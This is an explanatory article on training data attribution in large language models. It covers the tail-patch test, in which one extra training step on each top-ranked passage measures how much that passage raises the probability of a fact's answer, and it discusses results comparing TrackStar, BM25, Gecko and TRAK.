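# The tail-patch test: checking training data attribution in language models with one extra training step

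## What is training data attribution, and why is it hard to check in a large language model?

Training data attribution means estimating how much each example in a model's training set contributed to a given output. In a large language model, the examples are passages of text, often hundreds of millions of them. A developer who can find the passages that contributed to a wrong answer can filter them out before the next training run. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, also present attribution as a possible basis for crediting and paying the people whose writing went into the model.

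*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:". A model might complete it with "USA". Its training text may contain an encyclopedia entry on the college, a few alumni obituaries, a list of liberal arts colleges in Minnesota, and a great many web forms in which "USA" follows the word "country". Which of these made the model answer "USA"?

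The prompt and the text to be explained together form the query. The part whose probability matters, here "USA", is the target sequence. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. The logarithms of these probabilities, summed over the tokens of the target sequence, make up its log-likelihood, and the loss is the same number with the sign flipped:

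$$L(q) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target sequence, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If "USA" is a single token, the loss is about 0.69 when the model assigns it a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

Training lowers the loss on the training text. The gradient of the loss contains one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as that weight increases. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of passages and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers save copies of the weights from time to time, called checkpoints, and the final checkpoint is the finished model. Pretraining is the long first run on a general corpus, and fine-tuning is a shorter run afterwards on a smaller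 dataset.

An attribution method takes a query, scores each training passage, and sorts the passages by score. The passages it ranks as supporting the target sequence are called proponents.

### Stating the fact and moving the prediction

Someone who asks for the proponents of "USA" may want passages that state or entail the fact, from which a reader could learn where Carleton College is. Looking for these passages is called fact tracing. The person may instead want passages that influenced the model's prediction, whatever those passages are about. For example, a list of American colleges that omits Carleton could still have raised the probability of "USA". The names vary between papers. Chang and colleagues call a passage's support for the fact "attribution" and its effect on the prediction "influence".

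*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced fact tracing, the causal question of which training examples taught a model to assert a fact. Scoring methods on this task requires correct answers, but nobody has a list of the pretraining passages that caused a given answer, so the researchers injected facts into a model themselves. They took Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts each one expresses, picked out facts that a pretrained model could not yet complete, and fine-tuned the model on the sentences. They then counted every sentence that expressed a fact as a true proponent of it.

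They saw two weaknesses in this. A model can infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that places his birth in Honolulu, and the labels miss such indirect support. The pretrained model may also have already been close to giving the right answer, in which case the fine-tuning sentences had little effect. This second problem is a form of saturation, in which gradients shrink on text that the model already predicts well and further training on that text changes little. A companion dataset of invented entities avoids both problems, but it looks nothing like ordinary text.

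*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) then tested the labels themselves. On the Wikipedia benchmark, its gradient-based method, also called TRAK, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, well below the 0.77 of BM25, a keyword search formula that doesn't use the model. (The measure is 1 if the first correct passage always comes top and 0.5 if it always comes second.) But the order reversed when the researchers deleted passages from the fine-tuning data and fine-tuned again. Deleting TRAK's picks cut the model's accuracy on the affected questions by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's picks and only 12% for the passages labelled as stating the facts.

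The last figure is surprising because the model still got most of the questions right without the labelled statements of the fact. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine several facts or learn from the form of a sentence. For example, a passage explaining that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian might help it produce the word for a person from Korea. Missing labels may also contribute, as may the half-known answers that Akyürek and colleagues worried about. The experiment covered only 50 queries and a small model of 300 million parameters, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the result makes it hard to use whether a passage states a fact as a proxy for whether it caused the answer.

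Work continues on both fact tracing and influence. *DataDignity* (2026) studies fact tracing. It trains models further on fabricated encyclopedia articles and counts a hit if a valid version of the source article appears among the top-ranked documents. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) studies influence on open-ended generated text. A generated sentence may mix facts with style borrowed from many places, so there is no single source passage to retrieve, and a benchmark of correct passages doesn't help.

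### How the methods rank passages

Text retrieval is the simplest kind of ranking. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so "Carleton" counts for far more than "country". Gecko is a text embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. Neither method uses the language model under study, so each would return the same proponents for any model. That is fine for fact tracing but strange for a measure of influence.

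RepSim, short for representation similarity, does use the model. It compares the model's internal activations (hidden states) for the query with those for a training passage. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) take the last layer's hidden state at the last token and rank passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

Gradient-based methods compare how training on a passage would change the weights with how the weights would need to change to lower the loss on the query's answer. The gradient dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A large positive number means that a small step that lowers the loss on the passage would also lower the loss on "USA". Passages with very large gradients tend to rank highest for every query, whether or not they are relevant. Gradient cosine removes this advantage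 by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients.

The remaining methods add a curvature correction. It comes from influence functions, an older tool of robust statistics which estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more or less:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the training passage, $q$ is the query, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ shrinks the gradient along directions where the training loss curves steeply. Intuitively, if a passage moved the weights in those directions, training on the rest of the data would pull them back, so the passage has little lasting effect there. Without $H$, the formula is the gradient dot product.

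For a model with 8 billion weights the Hessian would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. The methods differ mostly in how they get around this:

- TRAK projects each gradient at random onto a much shorter vector and estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients.
- LoGRA, the method of Choe and colleagues, assembles the projection for each layer from two small matrices. For an 8-billion-parameter model they put the memory for the projection at about 1 GB, against 128 TB for the plain version.
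- TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, first rescales each weight's gradient by its typical size during training. Its curvature correction also damps whatever all queries of a task have in common, such as the wording "is located in the following country", and it ranks by cosine.
- LoRIF, from Li and colleagues, stores each shortened gradient as a product of thin matrices and keeps only the leading directions of the curvature. The saving in storage lets it work with longer, more faithful vectors.

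EK-FAC is often compared with these methods. It approximates the curvature without shortening the gradients, and it has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of queries.

Computing a gradient for every training passage takes about as much computation as one more pass through the training data, which for pretraining often costs more than a million dollars by Choe and colleagues' estimate. The result is a ranked list of passages, with no known correct ranking to check it against.

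### Removing a passage and training again

The obvious check, called leave-one-out retraining, is to delete the passage, retrain the model from scratch with everything else unchanged, and see whether "USA" has become less probable. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, did this for a model that recognises handwritten digits, and the changes predicted by influence functions closely matched the real ones. Their model was a logistic regression, which is an easy case because it trains quickly and its loss has no separate valleys in which a second run could get stuck.

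With language models, the first obstacle is the cost of pretraining. Chang and colleagues pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages, or about 160 billion tokens. Testing every passage by leave-one-out would take 365 million more pretraining runs. Testing only the ten top-ranked proponents for each of their 5,415 queries, one at a time, would still take up to 54,150. They regard even one pretraining run as expensive, and most developers of large models do only one, so they have no second run without a given passage to compare it with.

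A larger budget would not fully solve the problem, because training is random. Two runs on the same data differ in their starting weights and in the order of the examples, so they produce different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats this difference as noise that experimenters have to average out over repeated runs. The noise tends to be larger than the effect of a single example among many. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) measured leave-one-out effects on the 60,000 digit images of the MNIST dataset and got a mean p-value of 0.76, so the typical effect of one image could not be distinguished from the variation between runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the same difficulty for neural networks in general.

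Leaving out a single training example does have an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network on a table of measurements of concrete and at first found almost no correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects. Averaging over hundreds of random seeds raised the correlation towards 90%. Those extra runs might take an afternoon for a small network, but the same averaging would multiply the 54,150 pretraining runs above by several hundred.

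Researchers can get a clearer signal by dropping large parts of the data at once, as the linear datamodeling score does, but this also requires retraining many models, and Li and colleagues already call it infeasible at 7 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers can also create cases with a known answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes models on synthetic facts that were absent from pretraining, so only the inserted documents can be the source of those facts. This is a good way to compare methods, but researchers can't use it to check whether a particular list of proponents for Carleton College is right.

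### Adding a passage instead

A researcher can instead train the finished model on the passage once more and see whether "USA" becomes more probable. This requires only a short piece of extra training, rather than a whole pretraining run without the passage. But the model has usually trained on the passage already, so the test measures the effect of repeating it, which may differ from its original effect.

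One forerunner of the idea is Han and Tsvetkov's ORCA (2022), which used gradients to search the pretraining data of BERT, an early language model, for examples that supported its answers to plain prompts. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) adapted ORCA to OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. They searched 2.5 million pretraining passages for those whose gradients had the highest cosine similarity with the task gradient. They picked 400, trained the original model on them in a single pass, recomputed the task gradient on the altered model, and searched again, for up to five rounds.

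They checked the result by training the original model on the selected passages, in one pass of at most 125 steps, and comparing its accuracy with that of copies trained on equally many random passages. On a spam-detection task, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 64.7% with the selected passages and to 46.6% on average with random ones. On two of the six tasks, the selection did no better than chance. Extra training can change a model's answers whatever the text, so the random copies were needed to tell how much of the gain came from the choice of passages. A second control tested the altered models without worked examples in the prompt, and most tasks showed no gain.

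*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) also trains a finished model further, but it simulates removing an example by adding a term to the loss that approximately cancels that example's weight while training continues on the rest. This method must also correct for the effect of further training alone, and it needs separate training runs for each example.

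Han and colleagues measured how extra training on a few hundred to 2,000 passages together changed accuracy on a whole task. Chang and colleagues instead took a single extra training step on one proponent, starting from the final checkpoint, and measured the change in the probability of one target sequence. They call this a tail-patch step.

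## How is a tail-patch test carried out?

After an attribution method ranks the training passages for each query, the experimenter keeps the top k, called proponents. Chang and colleagues, who defined the test in October 2024, set k to 10 for their main results. The test doesn't use the method's scores beyond this ranking, so it works with anything that produces a ranked list, including BM25. Chang and colleagues also ran it without an attribution method, on sentences that a dataset labels as stating the fact in the query.

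### The procedure

1. Rank the training passages for a query and keep the top 10.
2. Load the final checkpoint.
3. Record the probability of the target sequence after the prompt.
4. Take one training step on a single proponent, with the hyperparameters of pretraining.
5. Record the probability again and subtract the first value.
6. Restore the weights, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for each of the other proponents.
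7. Average the ten changes, then average the results over all queries.

In steps 3 and 5, the experimenter feeds the model the prompt followed by the target, reads off the probability the model gave to each target token, and multiplies these probabilities together. The model doesn't generate any text. The target is the correct answer, even if the model would have written something else. Chang and colleagues' largest model got roughly 1,600 of the 5,415 test facts wrong, and they measured the probability of the correct answer for those facts too.

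The test counts only one wording of the answer, the query's target text, although Chang and colleagues accepted several names for the same thing when they marked the model's own answers. If a passage made the model more likely to write "United States", this would not show up in the probability of "USA". The form of the prompt matters for a similar reason. Their prompts end in a colon ("Carleton College is located in the following country:") because they found that this pushes the model to answer at once rather than continue the sentence.

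In step 4, the model trains on the proponent exactly as it would on any pretraining text. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, uses the loss on the proponent's tokens. The query isn't used in this step, so "USA" can only become more probable through the change in the weights.

Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. Chang and colleagues used the optimizer Adafactor, with a learning rate that started at 0.01 and fell with the inverse square root of the number of steps. If the decay began after the 10,000 warm-up steps, the rate had dropped to about 0.0023 by the end of pretraining. A tail-patch step differs from a pretraining step in the amount of text it uses, since it takes the gradient of one proponent rather than the combined gradients of 1,024 sequences.

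Step 6 keeps the proponents' effects separate. Without it, the second proponent would act on a model that the first had already changed, and we couldn't tell how much each passage contributed to the total. The step must restore both the weights and Adafactor's running estimates of how large each weight's gradient tends to be. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues also describe the original test as k separate tail-patches whose results are averaged, but they train on all k proponents in one batch.

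The extra training step involves very little randomness. It has no random starting weights or shuffled order of examples, and Chang and colleagues trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Running the same step twice should therefore give the same result apart from rounding, which is an advantage over leave-one-out retraining.

The procedure doesn't check whether the model trained on the passage. In one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, the candidates came from C4, the web corpus on which they had pretrained the model. In the other, they were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, which were not pretraining examples as such, though a web corpus may well contain some of the same text. A tail-patch step on one of these sentences measures what it would teach the finished model.

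### The formula

Write $\theta$ for the weights at the final checkpoint and $U(\theta, z)$ for the weights after one optimizer step on example $z$. Each query $q$ in the test set $Q$ has a prompt $x_q$, a target sequence $y_q$ and proponents $z_{q,1}, \dots, z_{q,k}$. The tail-patch score is

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ p\big(y_q \mid x_q;\, U(\theta, z_{q,i})\big) - p\big(y_q \mid x_q;\, \theta\big) \Big]$$

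The term in brackets is the change from one training step. The inner sum averages this change over a query's proponents, and the outer sum averages that result over the queries. Every query has equal weight, so the choice of queries affects the result. Chang and colleagues chose queries about facts that range from those mentioned in fewer than ten C4 passages to those mentioned in hundreds of thousands.

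Some later work uses the log-likelihood instead, including Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*. With separate steps for each proponent, as in the original, that version is

$$S_{\log} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \log p\big(y_q \mid x_q;\, U(\theta, z_{q,i})\big) - \log p\big(y_q \mid x_q;\, \theta\big) \Big]$$

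For a small step, the change in the target's probability is roughly its starting probability times the change in its log-likelihood, which is the amount by which the step lowers the query's loss. A log-likelihood gain of 0.044 therefore raises the probability by about 1.8 percentage points if it starts at 0.400, but by less than 0.05 points if it starts at 0.010. Scoring by probability and scoring by log-likelihood can rank two methods in opposite orders if one mostly helps targets that were already likely and the other helps unlikely ones.

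The log version is more practical for long targets. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.3, the whole sequence has a probability of about $10^{-26}$, and any absolute change in that number is too small to be useful. Single-word answers such as "USA" don't have this problem.

In pseudocode, the original test looks like this:

```
load the final checkpoint: weights θ, optimizer state s
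total = 0

for each query (x, y):
    proponents = top k examples for (x, y)
    before = p(y | x; θ)

    for each z in proponents:
        θ_new = one optimizer step on z, starting from θ and s
        total = total + p(y | x; θ_new) - before
        discard θ_new and go back to θ and s

score = total / (k * number of queries)
```

For the log-likelihood version, take the logarithm of both probabilities before subtracting.

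### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model gives "USA" a probability of 0.400 after the Carleton College prompt, and an attribution method returns three proponents. The experimenter takes a separate training step on each proponent, starting from the final checkpoint each time.

| Proponent | Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-likelihood |
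|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of colleges in Minnesota | 0.400 | 0.418 | +1.8 | +0.044 |
| Obituary of an alumnus | 0.400 | 0.409 | +0.9 | +0.022 |
| Page about a football match | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | | +0.9 | +0.022 |

The first entry in the last column is $\log(0.418/0.400)$, or about 0.044. The mean change for this query is +0.9 percentage points. If the test had only one other query, with a mean change of −0.3 points, the tail-patch score would be the average of the two, +0.3 points.

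The mean doesn't show that the football page had no effect. It would also be the same if the method had ranked the football page first and the list of colleges third. An experimenter who cares about the order can recalculate the mean with a smaller k. With k = 1, this query would score +1.8 for the order in the table and 0 if the football page came first.

### Are the reported percentages absolute?

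Chang and colleagues report their scores with a percent sign, such as +0.90% for TrackStar on the Wikipedia sentences. This could mean an absolute rise or a relative one. For a target that starts at 0.400, an absolute rise of 0.9 percentage points gives 0.409, while a relative rise of 0.9% gives 0.4036. The paper never uses the phrase "percentage points", so the reader has to work out which reading is correct.

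The absolute reading is almost certainly correct. The paper defines the metric as the change in the target sequence's probability and doesn't divide by the starting value. An appendix describes the score as a "target probability increase" from a step on a single proponent. In their slides for the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference, Chang and colleagues also describe computing the new target probability after the step and then evaluating the "average probability increase". On this reading, a score of +0.90% means that the target's probability rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points across proponents and queries.

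*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a different convention for its tail-patch metric. It divides the change by the starting likelihood and drops the sign, so its percentages aren't comparable with those of Chang and colleagues.

### Reading the sign of the score

A positive score means that, on average, a training step on the method's top-ranked passages made the target more likely, as it should if the ranking is good. A small positive score is weak evidence by itself, because a step on unrelated text might also make the target slightly more likely. *STRIDE* (2026) therefore subtracts the change that random examples produce.

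A positive score also doesn't show that the effect was specific to the query. A training step on a web form in which "USA" follows the word "country" could make "USA" more likely after any prompt about a country, including prompts about colleges in France. The gain for Carleton College would still count in full, because the test measures only the step's effect on that query's target.

A score near zero can have several causes. The proponents may have nothing to do with the query, which means the ranking failed. The method may have found helpful passages for some queries and harmful ones for others, so that the changes cancel in the average. Or the model may already give the targets a probability close to 1, so that even an excellent list of proponents can't raise it much. An experimenter can't tell these cases apart from the average alone, but can by looking at the individual changes and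 starting probabilities, which the test also produces.

A negative score means that training on the passages the method ranked as supporting the target made it less likely. For instance, if a query is about Carleton College but the method returns passages about Carleton University in Ottawa, training on them might shift probability from "USA" to "Canada". A programming error that reversed the sign of a gradient-based ranking would probably give a clearly negative score, since the method would return the passages whose gradients most oppose the query's. Chang and colleagues recorded one negative score, −0.02% for their version of TRAK. Because this score is so close to zero and the method found so few relevant sentences, its proponents were more likely irrelevant than harmful.

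### What the score grades

The score measures how well the attribution method works, not how much the language model knows or how often it is right. In a comparison, the model, the queries and the step size stay fixed, and only the lists of proponents change. If one method then scores +0.9 and another +0.4, the first found passages that move this model's predictions further.

Comparing scores across models can be misleading, because a less knowledgeable model often has more room to improve. Chang and colleagues saw this effect within a single model. Tail-patch steps raised the probability of the correct answer more for facts the model had got wrong than for those it had got right. This held even for BM25 and Gecko, which don't use the model to choose passages. They concluded that the correct answers to the missed facts were easier to make more likely, and that the proponents for those facts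 were not necessarily better. A weak model could therefore give a higher tail-patch score than a strong one with the same attribution method.

In the C4 experiment, the score also depends on only the top ten of 365 million passages for each query. A method that put the right ten at the top and shuffled the rest would score the same as one that ranked the whole corpus correctly.

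## What did the first large tail-patch experiment find?

Chang and colleagues introduced the tail-patch test in 2024 to evaluate TrackStar, their own attribution method. BM25, a keyword search formula, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact in a query. But a training step on a passage that TrackStar found raised the probability of the correct answer more than twice as much as a step on one that BM25 found.

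### The model, the facts and the candidates

The researchers trained their 8-billion-parameter model for two passes through the web corpus C4. They also trained two smaller models, with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order.

Their facts came from T-REx, a dataset of facts automatically linked to sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Each fact consists of two entities and a relation, such as Carleton College, "country" and USA. The researchers wrote a prompt for each of 97 relations, with the second entity as the answer. The largest model answered 32.4% of these prompts correctly, which is modest, but guessing would score close to zero because the model can write anything.

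To cover both obscure and famous facts, the researchers counted how many C4 passages mention both entities in each fact. They sorted the facts into six bands by this count, from 1–10 passages up to 100,000–1,000,000, and drew 1,000 facts from each band except the top one, which yielded only 415. Within a band, at most 25 facts could share the same relation and answer, which kept common answers like "USA" from dominating the average. They also kept at most 100 facts per band that all three models got wrong. As a result, the largest model knew about 70% of the final 5,415 facts, more than twice its usual rate.

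For the first experiment, T-REx labels which of the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences state each fact, with an average of 2.5 sentences per fact. The 365 million C4 passages in the second experiment have no such labels, so the researchers used another language model to classify whether a few consecutive sentences in a passage entail the fact. They checked a sample of these classifications by hand and found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

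### Better at finding facts, worse at moving the model

The researchers measured fact tracing by mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{r_q}$$

Here $r_q$ is the position of the first passage that states the fact. The next table shows MRR and the tail-patch score, which is averaged over the top ten proponents.

| How the passages were chosen | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
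|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx labels | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

The row for the T-REx labels is the most informative, because it doesn't depend on how well a search method works. Apart from some labelling errors, these sentences all state the fact. Yet a training step on one of them raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's sentences. For half of the queries, none of TrackStar's top ten sentences stated the fact. TrackStar also scored higher when the researchers counted only the top-ranked sentence.

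BM25's score is harder to interpret. If only two or three Wikipedia sentences state a fact, the rest of BM25's top ten must be about something else and may pull the average down. The C4 results have the same problem, and they include no score for passages known to state the fact. BM25 found at least one such passage for 84.5% of the queries, but its other nine could be irrelevant. So the C4 experiment shows that TrackStar's passages moved the model about 2.5 times as far as the results of a good keyword search, but it doesn't directly compare TrackStar's passages with ones that state the fact.

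The two measures also gave different rankings for Gecko, the text embedding model, and BM25. On the Wikipedia sentences, Gecko was slightly better at fact tracing but had a lower tail-patch score. But the published tables have no error bars, so a difference of 0.10 points may mean little.

Every method that the researchers ran on both C4 and Wikipedia scored higher on C4. They don't explain why, but C4 passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long, so the model may learn more from a single step. The C4 pool is also nearly twenty times larger, which gives each method more good passages to choose from.

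TRAK's poor result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' finding that deleting its picks and retraining hurt the model most. The main difference is the number of candidates. Earlier studies gave each query about 300 distractors, and in that setting Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401, close to the original result. With all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, the MRR fell to 0.001. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of normalization and to a correction for the model's confidence, which TRAK applies once per passage. Applying the correction to each token raised the MRR to 0.122. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using this version of TRAK on a large corpus.

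### Which parts of TrackStar helped?

TrackStar combines several changes to the plain gradient dot product. The researchers tested these changes on the Wikipedia sentences by switching them on and off:

| Version | MRR | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| With unit normalization | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| With unit normalization and curvature correction | 0.290 | +0.85% |
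| With unit normalization and optimizer rescaling | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| With all three | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar: all three, with curvature adapted to the task | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Unit normalization, which turns the dot product into a cosine, nearly doubled the tail-patch score here and raised it from +0.04% to +1.95% on C4. Both C4 scores come from versions that also rescaled each weight's gradient, as TrackStar does. Without normalization, long irrelevant passages often filled the C4 lists because their gradients were large.

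Normalization alone scored +0.65%, and adding curvature correction raised the score to +0.85%. Chang and colleagues note in their conference slides that this combination is essentially the method of Choe and colleagues. TrackStar scored only 0.05 percentage points higher, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence for normalized, curvature-corrected gradients in general than for TrackStar.

Adapting the curvature to the task, which reduces the influence of what the queries have in common, helped much more with finding sentences that state the fact than with finding ones that change the model's prediction. On the Wikipedia sentences, it raised MRR from 0.295 to 0.365 but added only 0.03 points to the tail-patch score.

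These corrections push down passages that would change the model's predictions on all sorts of text. Chang and colleagues found that these passages had lower tail-patch scores on average, and they conclude that the corrections mainly remove noise from the ranking. This result wasn't obvious beforehand, because the tail-patch test doesn't penalize a passage for changing predictions on unrelated text, so some of the passages pushed down could have scored high.

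TrackStar might have done better with more memory. It shortens each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and for the 8-billion-parameter model, both MRR and the tail-patch score were still rising as the gradients approached that length.

### What were TrackStar's passages about?

Among facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages entailed the answer, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. For example, a query about an Ethiopian might return a passage about someone else with the same first name. A model could use that passage to guess the country, but not to learn anything about the person in the query.

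Other passages supported the answer indirectly. One query was about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, which is "Dutch". TrackStar's top passage is a genealogical entry that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam and his ancestors' origin as the Netherlands. It doesn't mention any language or contain the word "Dutch". Most readers could still infer the answer from it, so the entry could plausibly have helped the model.

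Some passages simply repeated the answer. The model completed the prompt "Présent is in the following language:" with "English", although the dataset gives "French". Among TrackStar's proponents for "English" was a web page with a notice, repeated over and over, that an entry is available only in certain languages. "English" appears in every repetition. The page says nothing about Présent, but it could have made the model more inclined to name English as a language. (The tail-patch scores above use the dataset's answers, so the proponents for this wrong answer didn't contribute to them.)

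Other passages matched only the relation. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This might teach a model that places often share a name with their founders, which is a useful guess in this case.

A smaller number of passages had no visible connection to the query. Chang and colleagues suspect this is because a gradient adds up contributions from the whole passage. A long or repetitive text with many weak matches can then outrank a short text with one strong match, especially if the model already predicts the short one well.

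For very common facts, fewer proponents stated the answer. The researchers suggest saturation and errors in T-REx as causes. For example, T-REx includes the fact that "City" is in Finland, and it's unclear what a good proponent for that would be.

The researchers repeated the search for the 1,592 facts that the model had supposedly gotten wrong, using the model's own answer as the target. TrackStar found a supporting passage for 28.5% of these answers. Many of the answers were right, or at least defensible. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model called him an actor. Most of the other passages TrackStar retrieved were partial matches, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and general patterns.

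### Did the passages support the fact or just the word?

Chang and colleagues conclude that influence and fact tracing are different. But a passage can raise the score by making the answer more likely after every similar prompt, as the web form that puts "USA" after the word "country" does. It is a stretch to call this influence on a particular fact.

Their data contain some evidence for this. Sixty-two percent of TrackStar's C4 proponents contained at least one word of the answer, and Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages may raise the model's general tendency to produce it. They didn't measure the same answer after prompts about other subjects, which would have shown how specific the effect was. Their tables also don't include randomly chosen passages, the baseline that *STRIDE* later subtracted.

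However, containing the answer can't be enough to earn a high score. The T-REx labels require a sentence to mention both entities in some form, so nearly all of those sentences contain the answer or another name for it. They still scored well below TrackStar's passages. The printed examples also support this. Chang and colleagues show TrackStar's top passage for ten randomly sampled queries, and only two of the printed texts contain the answer. They don't give the probability change for each passage, so we can't tell whether the passage about Gerlaw City made "Walt Disney" more likely or the other nine made up for its failure to do so.

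One could still object that how a passage uses the answer may matter more than whether it contains the answer. A sentence about Carleton College might have "USA" at the end of an address, whereas the web form uses it much as the prompt does.

The task-adapted curvature correction partly addresses this. It ranks passages lower if they support only the shared wording of the prompts, and the tail-patch score rose slightly when it was applied, so such passages can't explain TrackStar's lead. But each answer appears in only a small share of the queries, so the correction may do little to lower the rank of a passage that makes "Paris" more likely after all prompts about cities.

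The researchers also checked whether the result depended on how they had worded the prompts. Besides the original set ("was born in the city of:"), they wrote one without the colon or the extra words ("was born in") and one with the subject at the end ("The birthplace of ... is"). They then repeated the search and the tail-patch test on the Wikipedia sentences:

| Passages | Original wording | Without the colon | Subject at the end |
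|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx labels | +0.52% | +0.55% | +0.39% |
| BM25 | +0.41% | +0.57% | +0.22% |
| Gecko | +0.31% | +0.30% | +0.01% |
| TrackStar | +0.90% | +1.16% | +0.79% |

TrackStar stayed well ahead each time, and BM25 and Gecko stayed ahead on fact tracing, so the colon doesn't explain the main result. The size of TrackStar's lead did vary, from about twice BM25's score without the colon to 3.6 times with the subject at the end. This check can't settle the objection, because a passage that makes "Paris" more likely everywhere would do well with all three wordings.

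The passages stating the facts also mattered less in Park and colleagues' removal experiment, so the gap is hard to explain as just an artifact of adding one step at the end. But their result doesn't show that the effects were specific to each fact either, because deleting many passages in which an answer is common could make the model less likely to give that answer.

I would conclude only that stating a fact is neither necessary nor sufficient for a passage to do well on this test. It is still unclear whether TrackStar's passages strengthened the model's link between Carleton College and the USA or just made the model more likely to guess "USA" in general.

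### Could better gradient methods close the gap?

TrackStar's low MRR may partly reflect a fault in how it ranks passages. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes one such fault, which the researchers call dilution. Standard methods combine the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, even though only a few may teach the fact. The usual training loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks on tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and these can be the tokens that state the fact.

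They tried two remedies on models fine-tuned with invented facts. One used a loss based on log-odds, which keeps gradients large for tokens the model predicts with high probability. The other scored each passage by its ten highest-scoring tokens. On one dataset that included misleading passages with similar wording, the share of correct passages found by the gradient dot product rose from 1% to 100%. TrackStar also improved, by 35 percentage points on average.

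Chang and colleagues tried log-odds gradients in 2024 and saw almost no change. But they also multiplied the gradients by a term that shrinks as the model becomes more confident, which largely cancels the benefit. The newer study leaves this term out.

The log-odds loss also helped in a removal test on real Wikipedia facts. When the researchers deleted the passages that TRAK ranked highest with this loss and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% for standard TRAK. So the same change can help a method find both passages that state a fact and passages that influence the model, and these two goals may be closer than the 2024 scores suggest. Dilution still can't explain the low tail-patch score of the sentences with T-REx labels, because no gradient method ranked them.

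### How far does the result generalize?

The gap depends on the model and the queries. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports nearly the opposite result for a small GPT-2 model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text. With ten proponents, BM25 scored 57.0% and TrackStar 8.9%, hardly above the 8.8% for random passages. This version of the test trains on all ten passages at once, and its percentages aren't comparable with Chang and colleagues'. It also covers only 25 queries and leaves out TrackStar's task-adapted correction.

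The queries may matter most. They were whole sentences written by the model, and the researchers attributed BM25's success to the many words these sentences shared with the training text. Keyword search is an excellent way to find the original when a small model has nearly copied a sentence. The Carleton College prompt gives it far fewer words to match.

Search and gradient methods often disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Gradient-based rankings had little in common with those based on text embeddings or shared words. Agreement varied by task but was similar across models. They compared the rankings only with one another, so their results don't show which passages had the larger effect.

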